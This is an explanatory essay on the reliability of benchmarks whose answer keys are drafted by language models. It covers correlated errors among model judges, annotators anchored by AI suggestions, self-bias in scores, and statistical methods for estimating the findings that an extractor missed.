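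Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity.

Adding more models helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel carries as much information as

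$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

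Using models from different labs, as Benhenda does, makes their errors somewhat less alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of tasks and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much such a difference is worth. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

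$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, which would raise that rate to 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing models from different families therefore removes less than a third of the excess over 1%. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same for same-family pairs (9.8%) and cross-family pairs (8.9%). These figures come from simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, so they may not carry over exactly to written answers.

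Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which have few possible wrong answers. Two models that extract a number from a filing could misread it in many ways, so they should give the same wrong number less often. This doesn't apply to omissions, because every model that leaves out a finding leaves the same blank.

### High agreement, lower accuracy

Labels from more recent models can match closely even when experts would reject them. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 excerpts from online mathematics lessons and asked why each student had gone wrong. The models could choose one of five reasons or label the excerpt as having too little information. Two researchers labeled the same 100 excerpts separately, then resolved their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

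The models agreed with each other (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs) more than with the researchers' final labels (0.52 to 0.60). A majority vote of the three models did no better, at 0.57. All three models tended to attribute problems to a gap in the student's understanding. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the student finished, so the researchers gave no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. The researchers labeled 21% of the excerpts as having too little information, while each model gave that label to only 9% or 10%.

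Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose many hard cases, and the two researchers' kappa was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the task is hard for people too. But a team that knew only how well the models agreed would have thought its labels much more reliable than they were.

The closest parallel to an extractor that reads documents for a benchmark is an accounting study. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) had four models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for limits that lenders had set, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four models received the same prompt and the same passages, which a program had selected using keyword rules.

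Gun explains with a little algebra why their agreement can hide an error. Write the output of model $a$ as the true value $Y$, plus an error $c$ that all the models share, plus an error $e_a$ of its own. The difference between two models is then

$$Z_a - Z_b = (Y + c + e_a) - (Y + c + e_b) = e_a - e_b.$$

When we compare the models' answers, the truth and the shared error $c$ both cancel out, so agreement measures only how much the models' own errors differ. The same holds for two reviewers who have accepted the same wrong row, with the extractor's mistake as the shared error.

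To show the effect, Gun changed one rule that all four models shared. Counting limits found in loan documents attached to the reports, as well as in the reports themselves, raised the share of companies with a limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model. Disagreement between the models changed by at most 0.3 points, so someone checking only the agreement rate could not have told that the narrower rule was missing anything.

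Gun then had other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of the reports in full. The full reading confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four extractors had found one, and found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. After weighting the sample, Gun estimates that about 5% of the reports that all four extractors marked as having no limit did state one, and that all four missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that had one. All 16 misses came from the rules the extractors shared. The keyword search had skipped the passage in some reports, and the prompt hadn't covered that kind of clause in others.

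The 5% depends partly on what counts as a limit, and it falls to about 1% under a narrower definition. The full readings also came from models, which may have missed some limits. Still, benchmark builders should expect this difference between the two kinds of agreement. When models agree that a finding is there, each has pointed to a passage, and they are unlikely to all accept a made-up one. When they agree that nothing is there, they may never have seen the right page. If two lists come from models that read the same selection, the same doubt applies to capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how much is missing.

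### Where agreement between models helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that models mostly have different blind spots in mathematics but share some in science, where models that are unanimously wrong tend to have applied the same convention or rule of thumb. A team could find out whether shared mistakes are a problem in its subject by checking a sample of agreed answers against the sources.

Agreement between models can also reveal human mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two models checked summaries for claims that the source text didn't support. When the models agreed with each other but not with the dataset's human label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. Degtiarev and colleagues similarly use unanimous model answers to pick out questions whose answer key a person should recheck.

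For this purpose the models don't have to be independent, because a person makes the final decision and a false alarm wastes only that person's time. But the adjudicators should not know which label the models gave. If they do, their verification also depends on the models, and some of their agreement will come from having seen the answer.

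## What happens to the benchmark

Errors that survive review affect the score of every system tested on the benchmark. Researchers can measure the effect by scoring one model twice, once against labels from people who worked unaided and once against labels from people who saw that model's suggestions.

### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in excerpts from recorded conversations. The main dataset had 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up the list of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on health decisions) and "Mistrust or Skepticism" (about vaccines). Five people annotated each quote, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

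One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen for each quote, presented in different ways:

- a list below the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- colored highlighting on the suggested answers in the form

The team rated GPT-4 with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

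The F1 score reaches 1 only if the model's labels match the key exactly. The extractor in the invented example has 93% precision and 84% recall, so its F1 score is 0.88.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
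| Quotes labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score of 0.79 and the count of 19 come from the group that saw the plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the answer key had changed. When the team repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

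The increase varied widely by theme. GPT-4's score on "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" rose from 0.28 to 0.82. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future" it stayed at 0.81, because unaided people had already mostly agreed with GPT-4. The inflation was largest where the model's reading of a theme differed most from people's, and an independent key matters most to a benchmark in those cases.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" covers people who considered research or evidence before deciding whether to get vaccinated. It was the rarest of three personal motives in the unaided labels, with 4 quotes, but tied for second in the assisted labels, with 19.

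Annotators had little sign that this was happening. Those with suggestions felt they understood the task better, and most groups felt more confident in their answers, but they did no better or worse on test questions about the task. They weren't faster either, although the times aren't quite comparable because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for each quote. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Highlighting the answers in the form produced the most cases where all five people agreed with GPT-4, as one would expect when everyone starts from the same suggestion.

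The task was subjective, and the annotators were not experts. Unaided workers often disagreed about the themes, so their majority vote isn't a reliable standard of truth. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have pointed to themes that people had overlooked, in which case part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 was justified, though the experiment can't show how much. The effect is probably smaller when experts check facts they can look up, such as a company's emissions in a given year.

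When the extractor is also a popular model, as with GPT-4o in *ExpertLongBench*, builders can end up testing it against labels it suggested, usually without intending to.

### How errors in the key distort scores

An extractor's labels can raise the scores of other models that resemble the extractor. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's unreviewed labels, its F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the labels of unaided people. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) uses the term self-bias when a generated test set favors the model that generated it. Llama's scores suggest that the advantage can extend to a model from a different company.

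Further evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards agency NIST has research teams run their systems on shared tasks. In the 2025 RAGTIME task, systems wrote reports from news articles in four languages. The key for each report was a set of short questions and answers that the report should cover. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write these keys, then checked whether the keys ranked 59 submissions in the same order as human-written keys did.

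Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the share of system pairs that they put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tau was 0.734, so about 87% of pairs were in the same order. With questions from Llama, it was 0.319, or about 66%.

Ten of the submissions came from Crucible, a system that used Llama to write its own list of questions and answers before writing the report. The Llama-written key scored these ten far too high. Li and colleagues expect that a version of Crucible built on Claude would get the same boost from a Claude-written key, but did not test this.

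Resemblance may not be the whole explanation. Llama's questions were also less tailored to the person asking for the report. When Li and colleagues compared both sets of rankings with scores people had assigned by hand, tau was 0.505 for each, although Claude's key ordered the top systems better. A builder should still avoid using an extractor from the same family as the systems being tested, since switching usually takes little effort.

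A tested system may also report a true finding that the key lacks. That finding earns nothing on a benchmark that measures only recall, and it counts as an error on one that also measures precision.

In the invented example of 500 findings, suppose two systems are tested on the finished benchmark. One is the extractor itself, which gives the same 450 rows as before. The other lists all 500 true findings with no errors. The answer key is the extractor's list, either in its original form or after the careful review described earlier.

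| | F1 against the key before review | F1 against the key after review | F1 against the 500 true findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| The perfect system | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The perfect system still scores lower than the extractor after the review. Nearly all of the marks it loses are due to the 80 true findings still missing from the reviewed key. Removing the last 10 wrong rows from the key would raise the perfect system's score only from 0.90 to 0.91.

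Automated audits can reveal such gaps by looking for questions on which every system gives the same "wrong" answer, but they work best for questions with one short answer. In a long list or report, a true finding that is missing from the answer key looks much like an unneeded detail.

The extractor's ability also limits what the benchmark can measure. If the benchmark measures only recall, a system that finds the 420 listed findings gets the same score as one that finds all 500. If it also measures precision, the system that finds all 500 scores lower, because the 80 unlisted findings count as errors.

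This limit concerns what the extractor noticed in the documents. Its questions can still be hard, because an extractor with a grammar book in front of it can write questions that much more capable models get wrong from memory. The limit matters most when the tested systems read the same documents as the extractor and have to find what is important in them. Such a benchmark may work well while its extractor is more capable than the tested systems. A year later, new systems may notice things the extractor missed, and the benchmark won't measure that improvement.

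### How two systems can change places

Lower scores for every system would do little harm if the ranking stayed the same. But the ranking can change when some systems are better than others at finding what the extractor missed. Suppose reviewers have removed every wrong row from the hypothetical answer key, so that it lists 420 true findings and lacks 80. Two systems are tested against this key, and neither reports anything false.

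| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed findings it found (of 420) | 370 | 345 |
| Unlisted findings it found (of 80) | 10 | 65 |
| All findings it found (of 500) | 380 | 410 |
| Recall according to the benchmark | 88% | 82% |
| True recall | 76% | 82% |

System A might be from the same family as the extractor and tend to overlook the same passages. It scores 6 points higher than System B on the benchmark, although B identified 30 more findings. If the benchmark uses F1 scores, A's lead grows to 10 points (0.93 against 0.83), because B's 65 findings that are missing from the benchmark count as errors.

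A little algebra shows when this can happen. Let $r$ be the recall of the key, $h$ the share of listed findings that a system finds and $u$ the share of unlisted findings that it finds. The system's true recall is

$$r h + (1-r) u,$$

but the benchmark shows only $h$. If A leads on the benchmark, B is nevertheless better when

$$(1-r)(u_B - u_A) > r(h_A - h_B).$$

A key with 84% recall wrongly ranks A above B only if B's lead on the unlisted findings is more than 5.25 times A's lead on the listed ones. If A leads by 15 points on the listed findings, B would have to lead by 79 points on the unlisted ones, but if A leads by one point, a lead of just over 5 points is enough. An incomplete key is therefore much more likely to swap two systems with similar scores than to put a poor system above an excellent one.

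The risk that the key ranks A above B when B is better overall depends heavily on the key's recall. At 50% recall, this happens if B's lead on the unlisted findings is even slightly larger than A's lead on the listed ones. Zabaleta and Lin's extractors recovered less than a third of the reported results in their papers, and a key that incomplete could rank two systems in the wrong order even when their true performance is far apart.

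If systems that identify more of the listed findings also identify more of the unlisted ones, the ranking will usually be right despite the benchmark's omissions. This assumption needs to be tested experimentally.

### Rankings in the TREC experiments

The best evidence that rankings can remain stable comes from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search documents and write an answer from what they find. The organizers gave teams 301 queries from Bing's search logs, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", and a collection of 113 million passages. Answers could be up to 400 words long.

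*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. The answer key for each query is a list of short facts, such as "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms", each marked as vital or good to have. A system's main score is the share of vital facts that its answer fully contains. In the automatic version, one model picks the relevant passages, and GPT-4o extracts the facts, labels their importance and checks each answer for them.

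NIST's assessors also made keys for 56 of the queries and checked the answers from 45 submissions against them by hand. For 36 queries they edited a draft from GPT-4o, and for the other 20 they read the passages and wrote the facts themselves.

| How assessors made the key | Queries | Time per query | Kendall's tau with the automatic ranking | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
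| Edited GPT-4o's draft | 36 | About 1 hour | 0.887 | 94% |
| Wrote the facts themselves | 20 | About 2.5 hours | 0.727 | 86% |

Even the lower figure is good, given that the automatic version used no human work. A team that wanted to know roughly which systems were best could have relied on that version.

The rankings agreed much less on single queries. Average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the type of key and score, so the two methods put only about 68% to 77% of pairs in the same order. The overall rankings agree more closely because they average over many queries. A missing fact may lower one system's score on a query about the slave trade and another's on a query about yogurt, and such losses tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out if the extractor favors the same system every time, as Llama's key seems to have favored Crucible.

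The facts themselves caused part of the disagreement. When Pradeep and colleagues kept the edited keys and used GPT-4o only to check answers against them, average tau on single queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. They suggest having people write or edit the facts and a model do the checking, since checking takes up much of the assessors' time.

The gap between 0.887 and 0.727 could have several causes. Pradeep and colleagues raise the possibility that the draft anchored assessors, which would make the edited keys more like the automatic ones. But the two methods covered different queries, and the 20 done without a draft may have been harder to score consistently. Rankings based on fewer queries are also noisier, and tau for the edited keys fell from 0.887 to 0.826 when only 20 of the 36 queries were used. Sample size therefore explains perhaps 0.06 of the 0.16 gap, and the remaining 0.10 could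 come from anchoring, the choice of queries or chance. To find out, assessors would have to make both kinds of key for the same queries, with different people making each.

The assessors who edited drafts changed them heavily rather than just approving them. They had the relevant passages in front of them and could add, delete or combine facts. They started from 30 facts and ended with 14 on average, so they must have removed or merged many more than they added.

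The limit on the number of facts also makes model-written keys look better in these results than they would in some benchmarks. GPT-4o was told to keep "only the most vital ones", up to 30 per query, and the automatic key then used the top 20. Assessors who wrote their own lists were also limited to 20. A model and a person are most likely to agree on the central facts, and a 400-word answer had little room for others. A benchmark that asks systems to find every side effect reported in 200 papers depends on the kind of minor detail that these lists left out.

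The high overall figures may also be partly due to weak systems, which any reasonable key will rank at the bottom. Li and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Clarke and Dietz in which tau between automatic and human assessment fell from 0.89 for 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. Li and colleagues did not find such a drop in their own data. With Claude's questions, tau was 0.748 for the 12 submissions that teams had marked as their highest priority and 0.734 for all 59. But a team's highest-priority submission isn't necessarily a strong one, so this was an easier test than using only the top-ranked systems.

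### The 2025 track

The next year's track used longer queries of two or three sentences and more capable extractors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed facts separately, and GPT-4.1 then merged their lists. Assessors judged 22 queries.

On the main score, fully automatic scoring agreed least with the assessors' scores. Agreement improved when assessors chose the relevant documents, and again when they also edited the facts. This matches the 2024 results. But every human key in 2025 began as a draft from the models, so the track can't show how the automatic ranking would compare with one based on facts that people wrote from scratch. Any fact that all four models missed and the assessors did not add is missing from both the automatic and human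 keys.

Kun-Third, a submission from a team at RMIT University, ranked very differently depending on how the organizers made the answer key.

| Who chose the documents | Facts | Who checked the answers | Kun-Third's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Edited | Assessors | 1st of 20 |
| Assessors | Edited | Model | Joint 4th of 76 |
| Assessors | Unedited | Model | 17th of 76 |
| Models | Unedited | Model | Joint 1st of 76 |

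The second and third rows differ only in whether the facts were edited. Kun-Third scored about the same on both, with 0.48 on the edited facts and 0.49 on the unedited ones. Most other submissions scored higher on the unedited facts than on the edited ones. For example, the top submission on the unedited facts scored 0.55 on them and 0.47 on the edited ones. Editing seems to have removed or changed facts that most systems had covered but Kun-Third had not.

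This doesn't show that the unedited key was worse. The top 17 systems in the third row were within 0.06 of one another, and with only 22 queries, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Kun-Third also returned to the top when models chose the documents too, so its rank did not fall steadily as the organizers automated more steps. The safest reading is that model-written facts are precise enough to identify a leading group but not a single winner, because the order within the group depends on details of how the key was made.

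### Two more benchmarks written by models

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) also found a favorable result in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*. They tested language models' knowledge of artificial intelligence by having them complete sentences with technical terms. The first benchmark, an expert one, contained 281 such sentences from a deep learning textbook. For the second, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4 a list of 20 keywords and had it write 50 sentences for each. Six models' results on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion.

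Six models are too few to support a strong conclusion. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.91 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.99. The comparison also covered only one field and only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. None was a Claude model, so the comparison could not reveal self-bias. It also could not reveal any limit set by the extractor's ability, because all six models were much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.

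Claude also wrote its sentences from keywords and its own knowledge, without extracting anything from documents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a strong model can write a test that separates weaker ones, but it doesn't show how an answer key performs when it lacks some of the evidence in its sources. Sharma and colleagues also built a third benchmark with a program that selected sentences from research papers by their keywords and word frequencies. No large language model wrote or chose the items, and the benchmark's correlation with the expert benchmark was 0.99. Builders who want simple factual questions may not need a model as extractor.

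Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *FinResearchBench II* almost entirely without human experts. They collected 104 queries, such as why a company's profits had fallen, from users of a financial research service and had ten commercial products write a report on each. For each query, models then read the ten reports and drafted yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, 14,450 in all.

Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged every report against every criterion for its query. The team kept a criterion only if all three models agreed on each of the ten reports, which left 3,687 criteria. It then dropped those that every report passed or every report failed, which left 2,600. The best product, Kimi, met 59% of these, and the worst, Perplexity, met 22%.

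Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience checked a sample of 4,052 judgments. On the 2,867 where the analysts were unanimous and the models were too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models can tell whether a report meets a criterion. But the analysts did not check whether the criteria covered what a good report should contain. Luan and colleagues call their criteria "gold" and say this means reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

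The ranking of the products was stable under several tests. Removing any one of the three judges left it almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Google's Gemini stayed in third place without the Gemini judge, so there was no sign that this judge had favored Google's product. The team also chose the criteria using only seven of the ten products, then ranked all ten. Across the 120 possible sets of seven, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.978.

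In all these tests, though, the candidate criteria came from the same 1,040 reports. If none of the ten products mentioned a lawsuit that should worry investors, the models would have been unlikely to draft a criterion about it. The counts suggest that this was a limitation. Of the 1,087 criteria that failed to separate the products, every report passed 1,056 and every report failed the other 31. Models that draft criteria from reports seldom require something that every report lacks, and the final filter removed the 31 criteria that did.

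Drafting from ten reports is still better than drafting from one. The criteria could include anything any of the products had found, which is why even the best product missed four in ten. A new product that found what the others found would do well on this benchmark, but it would get no credit for also finding the lawsuit. To see how much this matters, the team could draft the criteria from seven products' reports and check whether the other three score lower than they do on criteria drafted from all ten.

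## Estimating what the model left out

In the invented example, the extractor's list is missing 80 findings, and no sample of its rows, however large, can include any of them. To estimate recall, someone has to go back to the documents.

Four methods can help. The table applies them to the 200 documents in the example, plus 2,000 others that a filter discarded before extraction.

| Method | What people do | What it estimates | Extra reading |
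|---|---|---|---|
| Blind annotation | An expert lists the findings in randomly chosen documents without seeing the extractor's list | The extractor's recall | 20 documents, or about 400 pages |
| Elusion test | An expert reads randomly chosen documents from the discard pile | How many relevant documents the filter lost | 60 documents |
| Capture–recapture | Someone compares two separately made lists | The total number of findings, including any on neither list | None beyond the blind annotation |
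| Planted errors and deletions | The team alters or removes some rows before the review | How often reviewers notice | None, but reviewers spend time on artificial mistakes |

### Blind annotation of a random sample

The team picks documents at random and gives them to an expert who has not seen the extractor's output. The expert lists every finding, following the same instructions as the extractor, and someone matches the two lists. If the expert lists $n_2$ findings and the extractor also listed $m$ of them, the estimate is

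$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{m}{n_2}.$$

Suppose 20 documents contain 50 true findings. The extractor lists 42 of them, so its true recall is 84%. The expert lists 40, and 34 of these are also on the extractor's list, so the extractor's estimated recall is 34/40, or 85%. This is close to the true recall even though the expert misses ten findings, because the expert is about as likely to miss a finding the extractor listed as one it didn't.

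With only 40 findings, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 70% to 94%. That is too narrow if the misses cluster in a few documents, as they would if the extractor couldn't read one document's scanned appendix. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which compares a model's extracts from 50 court judgments with experts' annotations, accounts for this by resampling whole judgments. Here, a program would draw 20 documents at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate recall. It would do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

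To get an estimate within about five points either way, the expert would have to read nearly 70 of the 200 documents. With 20,000 similar documents, the expert would have to read only about 100, so this method requires reading a much smaller share of the documents in a large project.

Lawyers have argued about these estimates for years, because parties to a lawsuit often have to search huge collections for documents to hand over. They often use random samples of 385 or about 2,400 documents, with margins of error of five and two percentage points. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) point out that these margins apply to shares of the whole sample, not to recall, which depends only on the relevant documents in it.

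*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes a search of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. One search process had found 64% of these (interval 52% to 75%), and another had found 88% (interval 78% to 94%). At that rate of relevance, a sample of 385 would contain about 28 relevant documents, and an estimate that a search found 80% of the relevant documents would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

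The expert must not know what the extractor found. Grossman and Cormack compare assessors who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) recommends embedding blind assessments in the ordinary review. A benchmark team could do this by mixing the sampled documents with other blind annotation work.

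A low estimate may also reflect disagreement about what counts. In the opioid case, junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those they had accepted. Grossman and Cormack wrote in a 2021 article that one expert measured against another would reach only about 65% recall in tests of this kind. Experts should agree more often on facts such as a company's emissions than on whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit.

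The team can have a second blind expert read some of the same documents to tell disagreements from real omissions. If that expert also lists only 85% of the first expert's findings, the extractor is doing about as well as a person. Someone should also check the source for each finding the extractor didn't list and decide whether it belongs in the key.

### Sampling the discarded sources

To estimate what the filter missed, the team needs to review a random sample of the 2,000 documents it discarded, because blind annotation of the 200 documents that the extractor processed can't show what was in the others. Lawyers call this review an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

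If $r_0$ of $n_0$ sampled documents are relevant and the pile holds $N_0$ documents, the estimated number of relevant documents in it is

$$\hat{R}_0 = N_0 \cdot \frac{r_0}{n_0}.$$

If the filter kept $R_1$ relevant documents, its estimated recall is $R_1/(R_1 + \hat{R}_0)$.

Suppose an expert reads 60 of the 2,000 discards and finds nothing relevant. The formula then gives a recall of 100%, but that is only the best guess. If a share $p$ of the pile is relevant, the chance of drawing 60 irrelevant documents in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 4.9%, so the 95% upper limit is about 5%. (When a sample contains no relevant documents, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.)

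The 2,000 documents that the filter rejected could therefore still include about 100 relevant ones. If all 200 documents that the filter kept are relevant, its recall could be as low as 200/300, or 67%. At 2.5 findings each, the 100 missed documents would contain 250 findings, about three times as many as the extractor missed in the documents it read. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten relevant documents remain among the 2,000, the expert would have to read about 520 of them and find no relevant ones.

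Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve, so its true recall is 25%. If assessors sample 100 documents from the retrieved set and 100 from the rest, the recall estimates average 31%. About one sample in twenty contains none of the missed documents, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. Webber notes that a team that reports only a point estimate therefore has an incentive to sample as little as possible.

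The same caution applies to Zabaleta and Lin's check, which found two wrongly excluded records in a sample of 500 discarded ones. Their best estimate was 147 wrongly excluded records among all those discarded, but the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 530, so their screening may have kept anywhere from 77% to 99% of the records that should have passed.

Even a large sample can leave a wide margin of error in the number of missed documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation on the number 2399", a sample size that estimates the elusion rate to within two percentage points. In a pile of a million documents, two points is 20,000 documents.

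Assessors also know that every document in the sample comes from the discard pile. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied barristers reviewing documents for a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer. They compared elusion tests of a commercial search tool with a fuller test, which also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabeled or a rival tool had found.

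| Category of document | Recall in the fuller test | Elusion test by the original reviewers | Elusion test by other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave a higher recall than the fuller test in five of the six categories. Harbison and colleagues think this is because reviewers have a reason to find little in the discards, since every relevant document they find there lowers the recall they can report. Using other reviewers didn't reliably help. In a category with no fuller test, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall of 89% and the other reviewers' gave 15%. Another category was so vaguely defined that assessors could justify calling almost everything irrelevant, and its recall estimates were 98% and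 100%.

An elusion test also covers only one place where evidence can go missing. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that in the opioid case, the process with 64% recall had scored 100% on its own elusion test. Both figures were correct, because the discard sample contained nothing relevant but junior lawyers had seen and rejected many relevant documents. Before that study appeared, US courts had ordered companies to sample other sets of documents too, in lawsuits over insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers.

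An elusion test does not measure how many findings the extractor missed in the documents the filter kept, or how many findings reviewers wrongly deleted. A team therefore needs blind annotation as well, and can multiply the recalls from the two methods to estimate overall recall. If the filter kept 67% of the relevant documents and the extractor listed 84% of the findings in them, overall recall would be about 56%.

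### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If 10% of the next catch is marked, probably about 10% of all the fish in the lake are marked. Software teams use the same idea to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed.

In an extraction project, the extractor's list is the first catch and a blind expert's list is the second. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ true findings and share $m$, the estimated total is

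$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \cdot n_2}{m}.$$

In the 20 documents, the extractor listed 42 true findings and the expert listed 40, with 34 in common. The estimated total is 42 × 40/34, or about 49. The two lists together contain 48 different findings, so by this estimate one or two findings are on neither list. The true total is 50, so the actual number is two.

Dividing the extractor's 42 findings by this total gives a recall of 85%, the same as blind annotation gave. The two figures always match because $n_1/\hat{N}$ simplifies to $m/n_2$, so capture–recapture adds no new evidence about recall. It does estimate how many findings are on neither list, which the team needs to know if it plans to combine the two lists into one key.

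The team must remove wrong rows before applying the formula. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that wrong items in one list can inflate the estimate by a factor of one divided by that list's precision. If the extractor's 42 true findings came with three wrong rows, and the team counted all 45, the estimate would rise from 49 to 53. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the expert and the extractor worded three shared findings so differently that nobody matched them, the estimate would rise from 49 to 54.

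The lists must also be independent. Suppose the expert sees the extractor's list, confirms all 42 true findings and adds one. The second list then has 43 findings, 42 of them shared, and the formula gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{42 \times 43}{42} = 43.$$

The extractor's recall now appears to be 42/43, or 98%, when it is really 84%. The error doesn't show in the counts, because an expert who copied the list produces the same counts as one who found the same things independently. A team makes this mistake when it calculates recall from the findings its reviewers added.

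### Shared blind spots

Even a blind expert's list can be biased, because some findings are hard for anyone to find. Suppose 40 of the 50 findings are in the main text and 10 are in appendices. The extractor finds 95% of the main-text findings and 40% of the appendix findings. The blind expert finds 90% and 40%.

| | True findings | Extractor | Expert | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
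| Main text | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34.2 |
| Appendices | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 50 | 42 | 40 | 35.8 |

The extractor still lists 42 findings and the expert 40, but they now share about 36 instead of 34. The estimated total falls to 47, and the extractor's recall appears to be 90% instead of 84%. Neither reader influenced the other, but both tended to miss the same difficult findings, so they agreed more often than independent readers would.

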